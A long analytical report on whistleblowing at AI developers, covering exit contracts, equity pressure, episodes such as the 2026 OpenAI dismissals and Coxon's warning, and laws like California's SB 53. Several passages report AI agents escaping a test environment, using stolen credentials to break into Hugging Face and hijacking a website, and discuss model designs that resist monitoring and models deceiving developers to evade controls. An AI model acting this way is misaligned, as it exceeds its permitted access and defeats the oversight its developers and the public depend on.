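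The quality of these internal systems matters because most whistleblowers use them first. The AI Whistleblower Initiative cites SEC figures in which 75 percent of successful whistleblowers had first reported inside the company, as had 95 percent of those in documented retaliation cases. The second figure suggests that a policy against retaliation should name someone outside the reporter's chain of command. It does not prove that internal reporting is more dangerous by that margin, because a company can hardly punish someone for going to the SEC anonymously if it never learns who they are.

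### Which terms bind

Suppose the invented developer whose model took harmful actions in 40 of 1,000 trials used OpenAI's 2024 release. The table shows what an employee who signed it could do before and after the company dropped the nondisparagement term.

| What the former employee does | Under the full release | After the term is dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Calls the company reckless, giving no internal facts | Breach, with equity at risk | Allowed |
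| Publishes the 4 percent result | Breach | Still a breach of confidentiality, unless a whistleblower law protects it |
| Reports the result to a state or federal agency | Allowed, but with a waiver of money | Allowed, but the waiver of money still stands |
| Keeps copies of the test logs | Breach | Still a breach |

Dropping the term therefore does more to let former employees share their opinions than their findings. OpenAI's definition of proprietary information included data, "practices," "staffing" and "philosophies," which would easily cover an unpublished test result. A former employee could tell the public that the company was careless but would have trouble proving it.

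A court might well have refused to enforce the lifelong ban on criticism. American contract law generally requires each side to give something in exchange, and OpenAI gave departing employees only what they had already earned. OpenAI could have argued that its original equity grants had always required them to sign a release of claims when they left, but an employee who agreed to that would not have expected a permanent ban on criticism. OpenAI withdrew the ban without a public ruling on whether it was enforceable.

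Labor law also weakened the ban. In 2023, the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces workers' rights to organize, had severely restricted such terms in severance agreements. The decision did not apply to supervisors (IT Brew, 2024), so it might not have protected a researcher who led a team.

Other parts of a typical contract are much easier to enforce, and courts regularly uphold promises to protect trade secrets. A federal law protects someone who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. That protection doesn't extend to posting the secret online, and many dangerous results involve no violation. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026) reports that California now limits the confidentiality terms that large developers may impose, and bills in Congress would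 void some waivers.

Arbitration clauses are usually binding too. Under OpenAI's release, a private arbitrator in San Francisco would have decided any dispute, so the public would have seen no trial. Each side would have paid half the arbitrator's costs, and the loser would normally have paid the winner's legal fees. Even a former employee with a good argument that the ban was invalid would have risked a large bill by challenging it. The contract could also deter outsiders, as Jeffrey Wigand's agreement with Brown & Williamson had deterred CBS.

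### Pressure without a contract term

Equity gives employees a reason to stay quiet even if nobody asks them to, because those who resign lose whatever has not vested. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 after four months, over fears about where AI was heading. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that his equity would have started to vest two months later. He said that he now had nothing to gain from a higher Anthropic valuation, which made his warning more credible. He still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer.

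Vested shares can have a similar effect if their owner cannot sell them. Andrew Ho left OpenAI in July 2026 after eight months. He told Roytburg (2026), in *‘I’m just stuck’*, that he had about $700,000 in shares that he could not sell until after the company's initial public offering. He still said publicly that AI companies were overvalued and that the price could fall by half, but OpenAI had less reason to object to this than to the disclosure of a hidden danger.

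Employees also worry about finding their next job. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, and a researcher they all distrust might have to leave the field. This could happen without any contract and would be hard to prove. For employees on work visas, dismissal can also threaten their right to stay in the country. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) want Congress to protect whistleblowers from threats to their visa status. They also want explicit protection for equity, because courts have not settled how to treat unvested shares in retaliation cases.

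### What changes when a developer goes public

Once a developer's shares trade on an exchange, former employees no longer depend on tender offers to sell theirs. Insiders must normally wait out a lock-up period first, often several months. After that, the company has much less control over who can sell vested shares. Employees can still lose unvested shares, and someone who knows of a hidden finding serious enough to move the share price cannot lawfully sell on the basis of it before it becomes public.

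Employees also gain legal protection when a developer goes public. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act forbids public companies, which already include Google and Meta, from retaliating against employees who report shareholder fraud or violations of SEC rules. Gitau and colleagues point out that the Supreme Court has extended this protection to employees of a public company's contractors, which might help some outside testers. At a newly listed developer, an employee who believed the company had told investors a model was safe while hiding contrary results could have a claim under the Act, but one who thought the model was dangerous and could point to no misleading statement probably would not.

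### The case for confidentiality

Some of what AI employees know could do serious harm if it became public. A full report on whether a model can help make a biological weapon may include information that would help someone make one. Attackers may also be able to use a description of how a model got out of a test environment, or details of how the company guards its models against theft. OpenAI cites national security as a reason for its continuing ban on revealing trade secrets. A company that spends heavily on a training method would also lose much of its advantage over competitors if a departing employee could publish it. Staff may record their doubts less candidly if they expect them to become public.

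These reasons support keeping technical details secret, but they are a much weaker defense of a ban on criticism, and they hardly justify treating a company's "philosophies" as secret. The usual defense of nondisparagement terms is that a company can't easily answer a dismissed employee's story without revealing private information about other staff. That concern is fair in a dispute about someone's performance, but a developer can answer a safety allegation by publishing its test results with the hazardous parts removed.

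The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) proposes a government hotline or office to receive AI disclosures securely. An employee could then give officials the full finding with little risk of it reaching competitors. The public would learn of it only if officials published or acted on it.

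## AI employees who spoke out, 2024 to 2026

Despite these contracts, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have publicly criticized their companies' safety work since 2024. In the same period, OpenAI dismissed at least five people who had raised safety or security concerns or worked closely with outside safety researchers. The company denies dismissing them for those reasons.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner's security memo

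Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. In 2023 he wrote an internal memo arguing that the company's security was too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its models and methods. After a serious security incident, he sent the memo to members of the board. By his account, executives were angry that he had bypassed them, and the company gave him a formal warning. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024.

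OpenAI's official reason for firing Aschenbrenner was a leak. He had sent a brainstorming document about future safety measures to three outside researchers for comment. He said that he had checked it for sensitive material first and that staff often shared documents this way. When OpenAI identified the confidential part, he said, it pointed to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028. He also said the company told him he would have been warned rather than fired if he had not written the security memo.

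Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #8*, cautioned that Aschenbrenner's account was only one side of the story, though OpenAI had not responded to it for more than a week. He also pointed to another possible reason for the firing, which was Aschenbrenner's refusal to sign the staff letter demanding that the board resign after it briefly removed Sam Altman in November 2023. OpenAI later said that Aschenbrenner's security concerns had not led to his departure.

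The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and copied details of employees' technical discussions. Executives had told the staff and the board but not the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual and had taken no customer data. OpenAI had kept the breach from the public for more than a year. Aschenbrenner had alluded to it on a podcast, but the details came from anonymous sources. The incident concerned the company's security rather than a model's behavior.

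### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence." They argued that AI companies know a great deal about the abilities of their systems, the quality of their safeguards and the likelihood of various harms, but have only weak duties to tell governments and none to tell the public. Ordinary whistleblower laws, they wrote, mainly cover illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. They asked the companies for four commitments:

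1. not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or to punish such criticism by withholding vested equity;
2. to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organization;
3. to let employees raise concerns with the public as well, as long as they protect trade secrets;
4. not to retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

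The fourth request goes much further than the others because it would excuse people who disclose secrets. The signers accepted that employees should first use an adequate anonymous process where one existed. They did not specify who would decide that the process had failed, and a company would be unlikely to leave that decision to the employee.

Six of the 13 signed anonymously, including all four who then worked at OpenAI. OpenAI replied that it agreed on the need for "rigorous debate," according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), and pointed to its anonymous hotline and its Safety and Security Committee. It had announced the committee a week earlier and put many of its board members on it, as VentureBeat noted. OpenAI did not address the fourth request in its reply.

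One of the signers, William Saunders, testified to a Senate subcommittee that September. Saunders (2024) said he had resigned because he "lost faith" that OpenAI would make responsible decisions on its own, and he called for independent oversight and for companies to share their test results. He also told the senators that for long periods, weaknesses in OpenAI's access controls would have let him or hundreds of other employees steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. He was speaking from memory about past conditions, but companies do not normally volunteer this kind of detail.

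In 2025, former OpenAI employees, including several who had signed the letter, submitted an amicus brief, a document in which people outside a lawsuit offer the court information or arguments. Fortune reported that they accused the company of abandoning its nonprofit mission. Their complaint was about OpenAI's conduct as an organization, not a dangerous test result.

### The executive who opposed a product launch

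In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive. Sayidali and colleagues, relying on the Wall Street Journal, write that in the preceding weeks she had objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The product was "adult mode," a planned setting that would let ChatGPT produce sexual content for adults. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

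The timing is suspicious, but it does not prove retaliation. A company might dismiss a manager over a genuine complaint, or it might use a complaint that it would have ignored if the manager had been less troublesome. To tell which happened, an outsider would need to see the complaint and records of how OpenAI had handled similar ones. Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for stronger whistleblower laws, think that almost nobody could prove retaliation in such a case, and that other employees will draw their own conclusions.

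OpenAI had already announced the plan for sexual content, so the new information was that a senior employee had opposed it. The public did not get any internal research on the danger to children.

### Jacob Coxon's warning

Coxon's resignation from Anthropic attracted far more attention than any earlier one. On September 8, 2026, he wrote on X that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all" before 2030. He accused OpenAI and Anthropic, where he had worked, of racing ahead irresponsibly. OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's servers that summer, and NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) lists this among his reasons for leaving.

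His main claim was about his colleagues' beliefs, and two of them quickly confirmed it. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who still worked at Anthropic. Hubinger repeated the claim almost word for word, and Marks wrote that human extinction could come within a few years.

Dozens of members of Congress called for action. According to Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026), the response was broader than after earlier warnings by AI staff and included lawmakers who rarely discuss AI. But the House had only four more days in session before the November election, and its Republican leaders showed little urgency. A senior Democrat told Solender anonymously, "I think he's wrong," and said that people who make extreme predictions usually become less credible.

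On October 5 Coxon testified to the New York City Council that on the current path humanity would "more likely than not" lose control of AI. Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo were also on the witness list. The Straits Times reported in *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had agreed to send representatives after Council Speaker Julie Menin's office warned that it could subpoena them. The hearing lasted just over ten hours, and BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts* (2026) lists 106 speakers.

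Menin asked the company representatives to put a number on the risk of catastrophe. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI answered that she did not know, and that a chance of 1, 10 or 20 percent would be equally unacceptable. ABC News' *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) reports that Menin called this "flippant at best." But Dwyer conceded that the danger might be real, unlike the tobacco executives who gave Congress flat denials, so a leaked memo would have less to contradict.

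Menin also wanted more specific evidence. *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026) reported that she invited current and former employees to come forward, publicly or in confidence. One of her bills would give whistleblowers who report violations by AI companies a share of the resulting fines. Someone who gave a warning as general as Coxon's would receive nothing under that bill, because the warning identifies no violation.

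### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang worked on safety at OpenAI. In July 2026, the company revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Korbak and Balesni helped investigate the incident. OpenAI let two safety organizations, METR and Redwood Research, examine internal records of the attack, and Korbak was their technical contact. METR published a detailed report in late August.

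Wang managed programs on the safety team. According to the three, she coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety work can catch up. In July, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for such a slowdown.

Balesni worked across companies on commitments to keep advanced models monitorable. Developers look for misbehavior partly by reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, but some designs let a model do more of its thinking internally, where nobody can read it. On September 1 The Information published an article about security concerns over a secret technique in OpenAI's Astra model. Eight days later Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) sent OpenAI questions about Astra's "opaque recurrence" and "recurrent depth," which are designs of this kind. In one question, the office assumed that OpenAI had acknowledged that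 Astra would be harder to monitor. The three researchers deny that they were The Information's source.

The Wall Street Journal reported their dismissal on October 1. OpenAI said that they had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures. In posts a week later, each of them described a different reason:

- Korbak said that OpenAI had objected to the way he communicated with METR. The company told him this orally and gave no examples. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
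- Balesni said that OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organizations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denies.
- Wang said that OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email. The company had given her access for recruiting, and when she no longer needed it she asked the IT department to remove it, but it did not do so.

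On October 8 they also published a four-page letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. They urged the company to keep its models monitorable, to honor its promise to bring in outside evaluators, and to let its safety staff talk openly with outside researchers. They feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end or restrict METR's work, and said the dismissal had already made former colleagues "afraid to speak."

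OpenAI answered the next day that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out," according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It gave NPR an internal memo in which a research leader "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations. The company said it remained committed to outside evaluators. As the dispute went on, OpenAI's accusations became broader but no more specific. It described a pattern of misconduct to Forlini (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator.

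More details appeared later in October. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they used disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. The chats were on Signal, an encrypted messaging app that can delete messages automatically after a set time. Many people use that setting for ordinary privacy, but it may leave OpenAI unable to prove what the researchers wrote, and the researchers unable to prove that it was harmless.

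OpenAI suspected the three fired researchers of passing on model designs, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). Model designs are trade secrets, and a company could want to protect them regardless of its views on safety research. Police had also recently arrested an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room, which gave the company reason to worry about spying. Nobody has publicly connected the three researchers to that case.

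The two sides' accounts may be less contradictory than they seem. The researchers wrote in their letter that Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. If OpenAI required approval for all such sharing, he could have broken the rule without revealing a secret. If he had approval, the accusation against him must be based on something else. Aschenbrenner's case depended on much the same question, whether an employee could remove sensitive details from a document himself and then send it to outside researchers.

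Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman on October 29 with 11 sets of questions and asked for answers by November 13. They asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. OpenAI has not published the rules it says the researchers broke or the evidence against them. It is unclear whether the researchers handed over their phones voluntarily, or whether OpenAI has been as harsh with employees who broke the same rules for other reasons. METR declined to comment on the dismissals, so its view of Korbak's conduct is not public.

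If OpenAI has good evidence that the researchers leaked model designs, the case is little evidence of how it treats people who raise concerns. But because OpenAI has stayed silent, employees who work with outside evaluators now know that this contact can end in dismissal, but not which messages would cross the line. Their safest response is to tell evaluators as little as possible, which would weaken outside reviews even if OpenAI never restricts them.

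Casar's letter also cites a New York Times report that, months before the Hugging Face break-in, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast for the models to ship on time. OpenAI's August 31 reply to an earlier letter from Casar did not mention these warnings. Of all the episodes, this one comes closest to the tobacco pattern, because employees identified a specific danger, executives knew about it, and Congress learned of it from a newspaper.

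### What reached the public

The table separates specific hidden findings from complaints about company conduct and from general warnings. The second column lists only findings about a particular weakness or danger.

| Episode | Specific hidden finding | Company conduct | General warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Weak security and a break-in; the details came from anonymous sources | Says OpenAI punished him for going to the board | Yes, in later writing |
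| "Right to Warn," June 2024 | None | Contracts that block criticism | Yes |
| Saunders, September 2024 | Past weaknesses that would have let staff steal models | Says he lost faith in OpenAI's decisions | Yes |
| Former OpenAI staff, 2025 | None | Abandoning the nonprofit mission | No |
| OpenAI safety executive, January 2026 | None | Dismissal soon after an objection | No |
| Two OpenAI employees, 2026 | Poor monitoring of models in tests | Executives put the schedule first | No |
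| Source of the Astra article, September 2026 | A design that might make a model harder to monitor | Secrecy about the technique | No |
| Coxon, September 2026 | None | Racing ahead irresponsibly | Yes |
| Korbak, Wang and Balesni, October 2026 | None made public | Dismissals with disputed reasons | Partly, in their appeal to preserve monitoring |

The most common type of episode was a complaint about company conduct, and four of the nine episodes involved a specific weakness. No insider published an internal test report or risk estimate in any of the nine. The leaked papers that embarrassed OpenAI most were its exit agreements, which are contracts. The claim that AI insiders have mostly given warnings and few documents is therefore about half right, since it holds up well on documents but not on warnings.

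The best counterexample is a leaked set of internal rules for Meta's chatbots, which Reuters reported on in August 2025. The rules permitted "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed those passages after the reporters asked about them. As with Addison Yeaman's memo, the company's own words damaged it. But the document recorded what Meta allowed, not what its researchers had found about the harm.

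The nine cases are also a biased sample, since they include only people whose stories reached the press. An employee who quietly gave a test report to a regulator would not appear in the table.

### Why there are so few documents

Developers may have little to hide, though that cannot be the whole explanation. They publish many alarming results themselves, and OpenAI announced the Hugging Face break-in without waiting for a leak. Coxon's colleagues could agree with him openly because the fear of extinction was no secret at Anthropic. But OpenAI kept the 2023 hack quiet for more than a year and did not tell Casar about its employees' warnings. Blumenthal's office also asked why OpenAI had not disclosed that its agents hijacked a German website, which outside researchers suggest the company knew about by June 2026. Outsiders found evidence of the hijacking because the agents had left traces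 on someone else's system, which a bad result from a purely internal test would not do.

The threat of punishment fits the evidence better. Hubinger and Marks stated a frightening opinion under their own names, and more than a thousand employees signed the letter on pacing. The people who lost their jobs over information had allegedly passed material to outsiders or, in Wang's case, opened an executive's email. Employees responding to that difference would speak freely about AI in general but keep quiet about particular results, which is roughly what has happened. But conscience would produce the same pattern, because many safety researchers believe that leaking technical details could help attackers or speed up competitors, and they might hold back documents even if nobody threatened them.

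Some insiders may also think a public warning is enough. Coxon got the attention of Congress with only a few posts, while Merrell Williams spent years trying to get anyone to look at his papers. Within days of Coxon's posts, Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk all agreed that AI development should slow down. But the federal government's main step that month was an agreement, signed by President Trump, that set out voluntary measures and largely left the companies to police themselves. A warning also gives skeptics nothing to check. The Democrat who thought Coxon was wrong could dismiss him in a sentence, but a test report on a model that customers were already using would have been harder to dismiss.

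Fear of punishment and conscience probably explain most of why so few documents have leaked, and the success of general warnings makes leaking seem less worth the risk. The period is also short. Williams's leak took about six years, so someone who began collecting test reports at an AI developer in 2024 could be working at the same pace and not have published anything yet.

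## Which AI employees the law protects from retaliation

If fear of dismissal is one reason so few findings have leaked, a law against retaliation could make employees more willing to report them. Such a law does not stop a company from firing anyone. It lets the employee sue or complain to an agency afterwards, and only if the disclosure met the law's conditions. An employee who has seen a hidden finding would need to answer five questions, in this order:

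1. Does the law cover me?
2. Does it cover this finding?
3. May I tell this recipient?
4. What must I prove if the company punishes me?
5. What do I get if I win?

A "no" to any of the first three normally ends the claim. No single American law protects everyone in private companies who reports a danger. The answers vary with where the employee works, whether the developer's shares trade publicly and whether it sells to the government. These are the main laws:

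- SB 53, in force since January 2026, added a chapter on AI whistleblowers to California's Labor Code. The full text is in the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025).
- Section 1102.5 of the same code protects employees in every industry who report violations of law.
- Section 740 of New York's Labor Law protects reports of dangers as well as violations. New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, relies on existing state law to protect whistleblowers, according to the San Francisco Public Press.
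- The Illinois Whistleblower Act is also a general law. Employees could use it to report breaches of the state's AI safety law, SB 315. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives the start of 2027 as the date when both SB 315 and the RAISE Act take effect.
- The European Union's whistleblower directive of 2019 has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act since August 2026.
- The Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank Acts protect Americans who report securities violations.
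- Two federal statutes protect people who work for government contractors.

### Who can use these laws

SB 53 gives its special protection to a "covered employee" of a frontier developer, meaning one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents." The statute defines four kinds of incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers produced by training that determine how it behaves), and this causes death, injury or property loss;
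- a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, turns into actual harm;
- loss of control of a model causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

It is unclear how many employees this covers. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, from the Institute for Law & AI, describes a narrow reading that covers only a developer's safety team, or just part of it, and a broad one that covers anyone with some responsibility for information security. The wording gives the broad reading some support. SB 53 defines "critical safety incident" twice, and only the definition in the whistleblower chapter includes a theft of model weights that causes nothing worse than property loss. Preventing such thefts is a security engineer's job. An engineer who designs the chat window is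 probably not covered under either reading.

Section 1102.5 covers every employee in California, but neither it nor SB 53 covers contractors. This gap is large because developers often hire contractors to attack their models in search of weaknesses. LawAI thinks a contractor who works full-time for one developer over a long period could argue in court that they should be treated as an employee. New York's law expressly covers former employees and individual contractors. Illinois's law does not cover contractors who are truly independent.

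The EU directive protects the widest range of people, including contractors, job applicants, shareholders, volunteers, and colleagues or relatives whom the company might punish in the whistleblower's place. LawAI regrets that California does not protect relatives, since couples in the San Francisco Bay Area often both work in AI. But the directive works through each member country's own legislation, so it mainly helps people who work in Europe. An OpenAI researcher in San Francisco would have trouble using it, and Google DeepMind's London staff come under British law.

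### Which findings count

SB 53 protects a covered employee who reports a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, if the danger comes from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

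The employee needs only "reasonable cause to believe" in the danger, not proof that the disaster would happen. The threshold applies to the size of the possible harm, not its average, so a 1 percent chance of injuring 1,000 people could qualify even though it amounts to 10 expected injuries. That would depend on whether a court considered a 1 percent chance "material," a word the statute leaves undefined. Few employees could predict the ruling, and LawAI fears that this uncertainty will keep people quiet. It also notes that a risk of 49 deaths would not count. A cyberattack that a person orders a model to carry out also falls outside this part of the definition, whatever its scale.

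The words "single incident" exclude even more. LawAI gives the example of a model that threatens hundreds of lives through separate events at different times. Cigarettes fit that description almost exactly, because they killed hundreds of thousands of Americans a year in separate deaths. If SB 53's test had applied to tobacco, Brown & Williamson's cancer research would not have met it.

An employee in California can also report that the company has broken the law, and SB 53 makes this much more useful. Large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results when they release a new model. All frontier developers are barred from making materially false or misleading statements about such risks. Hiding a bad result can therefore be illegal in itself, and under section 1102.5 any employee may report it,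 including one with no safety role. For concealed findings, this is probably the most important thing SB 53 does for employees. However, these rules do not cover dangers too small to count as catastrophic, and a company has a defense if its statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

New York and Illinois protect employees who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, with no minimum number of deaths. LawAI notes that New York's protection extends to significant harm to one person. The EU directive protects only reports about breaches of law, but these include reasonable suspicions, breaches that are very likely to happen, and attempts to conceal breaches. Since the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, concealing a bad test result could easily raise a reasonable suspicion of a breach.

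The securities laws usually protect an employee who reports a danger only if the employee can connect it to something the company told investors. Sarbanes-Oxley also covers reports of wire fraud, so an employee of a publicly traded developer might argue that it protects reporting online lies to customers about a model's safety. That case would be harder to win than one about a false statement in a share prospectus.

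Laws protecting employees of government contractors may also cover some AI employees. Section 4712 of title 41 of the US Code, which Gitau and colleagues discuss as a model for protecting outside evaluators, covers employees of federal contractors and subcontractors. It protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, which it lists separately from wrongdoing on the contract. Section 4701 of title 10 provides similar protection for employees of defense contractors. The Public Press notes that the Defense Department announced partnerships with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025. Employees of a developer with such a contract could argue that federal law already protects them when they report a dangerous model to the right official, though a court might require some connection between the danger and the contract.

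### Who may receive the finding

SB 53 protects covered employees who report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The statute does not define "federal authority," and LawAI warns that the term may not include members of Congress. Journalists and outside evaluators are not on the list, so the messages to METR from the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 would not count as protected disclosures, even if their case met the law's other requirements.

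Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give each person who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. Officers and directors receive the reports and the company's responses at least quarterly, except that a report accusing one of them does not go to that person. LawAI found that an employee needs only "good faith" to use the channel but "reasonable cause" to be protected from retaliation. Someone who reports an honest but poorly founded worry and is then identified may therefore have no claim under SB 53. The law also does not forbid the company from trying to identify who wrote an anonymous report, which may be quick if only 15 people have seen a test result.

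New York normally requires employees to raise the matter with a supervisor before going to a public body, so that the employer has a chance to fix it. Employees can skip this step in several situations, including when there is an imminent and serious danger to public health or safety, or when they reasonably believe that telling the supervisor would lead to destroyed evidence or other concealment. Someone who has found a deliberately hidden result might well qualify for an exception. New York's law expressly counts Congress as a public body.

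None of these American laws clearly protects an employee who goes to the press. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), the federal appeals court that covers California ruled against two Boeing auditors who had given information to a newspaper. The court held that Sarbanes-Oxley protects only disclosures to the recipients it names, which do not include the media. The EU directive does protect someone who goes public after the authorities have failed to act in time, or who reasonably believes there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public.

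A protected report may never become public, because SB 53 exempts whistleblowers' reports from California's public records law. The attorney general may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first strongly consider trade secrets and security. Officials may also be able to do little with a properly made report. According to LawAI, the attorney general has no clear mandate to step in if the company has broken no law, and no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks.

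### Proving retaliation, and what the employee can win

Suppose a safety researcher reports a finding to the attorney general in March, and in April the company dismisses the researcher for sending a file to a private email account. Under SB 53, the researcher must first show that the report was more likely than not a "contributing factor" in the dismissal. The report doesn't have to be the main reason. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the researcher anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. How it had treated other employees who sent files to private accounts would matter a great deal. Outsiders lack this kind of evidence about OpenAI's dismissals, but a lawsuit could force a company to produce it.

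The researcher can also ask a court for a temporary order before the case ends. The judge must grant suitable relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, and must consider whether the punishment would frighten other covered employees. An appeal does not suspend the order. For a researcher whose shares are still vesting, getting the job back quickly could be worth more than damages years later. The company could still discipline the researcher for unrelated conduct.

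An employee who wins a lawsuit can recover lawyers' fees as well as damages. LawAI puts the state's penalty at up to $10,000 per violation, compared with a maximum of $1 million for breaking SB 53's publication and reporting rules. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the minimum for a "large" developer, takes in $10,000 about every ten and a half minutes. The threat of a lawsuit is therefore the main deterrent, but SB 53 does not ban clauses that send such disputes to private arbitration. If such a clause is enforceable, the company's evidence might never become public.

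New York law allows reinstatement, lost pay, a civil penalty of up to $10,000 and, for willful retaliation, punitive damages. The EU directive helps employees most by making retaliation easier to prove. Once they show that they made a protected report and then suffered harm, the court presumes retaliation and the employer has to justify its actions.

Sarbanes-Oxley uses the same "contributing factor" test as SB 53 and forbids mandatory arbitration. Employees must complain to the Labor Department within 180 days. Dodd-Frank offers double back pay and also applies to private companies, but the Supreme Court held in 2018 that it protects only people who have reported to the SEC. An employee fired after telling a manager but before reporting to the SEC would have no claim under it. Whistleblowers also receive 10 to 30 percent of what the government collects under Dodd-Frank when penalties exceed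 $1 million. California and New York offer no such reward for reporting a dangerous model.

### Why California narrowed its law

Early drafts of SB 53, sponsored by state senator Scott Wiener, protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer, according to the Public Press. An expert panel convened by Governor Gavin Newsom had also recommended protecting contractors and third parties. Between September 2 and 5, 2025, less than a month before Newsom signed the bill, amendments limited the protection to employees responsible for addressing critical safety incidents and set a higher threshold for what they could report.

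Critics objected to both changes. Margaux Ewen of The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers, said the narrower definition threatened transparency in an industry with little regulation. Tracy Rosenberg of the campaign group Oakland Privacy said an employee would need "a crystal ball" to show that a risk would cause enough damage. The Public Press compared SB 53 with the federal laws for aviation, cars and railroads, which protect contractors and cover any safety hazard. California's health care law protects employees, contractors and patients who report suspected unsafe care.

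SB 53 protects reports of a danger, which is by definition something that has not happened yet, so the Public Press's comparison is wrong to state that the law gives no protection before harm occurs. The mistake seems to come from the law's list of critical safety incidents, most of which involve actual harm, but that list determines which employees are covered, not what they may report. When the Public Press asked Wiener whether the law protected people who spoke up before harm occurred, he answered, "I think it would be before or after," which is correct for catastrophic risks. Another clause only prevents a fall in share value from counting toward the $1 billion of property damage, but the Public Press treats it as a limit on what a whistleblower can recover.

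Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a group that co-sponsored the bill, gave the fullest defense of the narrowing. He said that if too many people had protection, more of them might use it unfairly against the companies, and that developers wanted to keep their trade secrets and avoid being "dragged in public or in private." The concern about secrets is weaker because SB 53 does not protect leaks to the press. Outside the company, it protects reports only to government authorities, and those reports are exempt from public records requests, so extending the law to product engineers would not make secrets public. But more people could then send secrets to a government office, which might not guard them well.

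LawAI gives a better reason for limiting protection to people who work on safety. It argues that they are best placed to judge a catastrophic risk, so their reports should be better informed, and that a small office handling too many weak complaints could miss a serious one. This is a decent argument for sorting reports by quality after they arrive, but a less convincing one for letting a company fire a contractor who found the problem first.

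Wiener said he could not recall the details of the late changes. His staff confirmed that he had talked with TechNet, a trade group that represents AI companies, and that Anthropic had provided "technical assistance." Nobody has shown who asked for which amendment. Wiener also had reason to compromise, because Newsom had vetoed his broader AI bill, SB 1047, a year earlier.

### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792; U.S. Congress, 2025) on May 15, 2025. Chris Coons, one of the five, argued that technology companies know far more about the dangers of their products than regulators or the public do (Office of Senator Coons, 2025).

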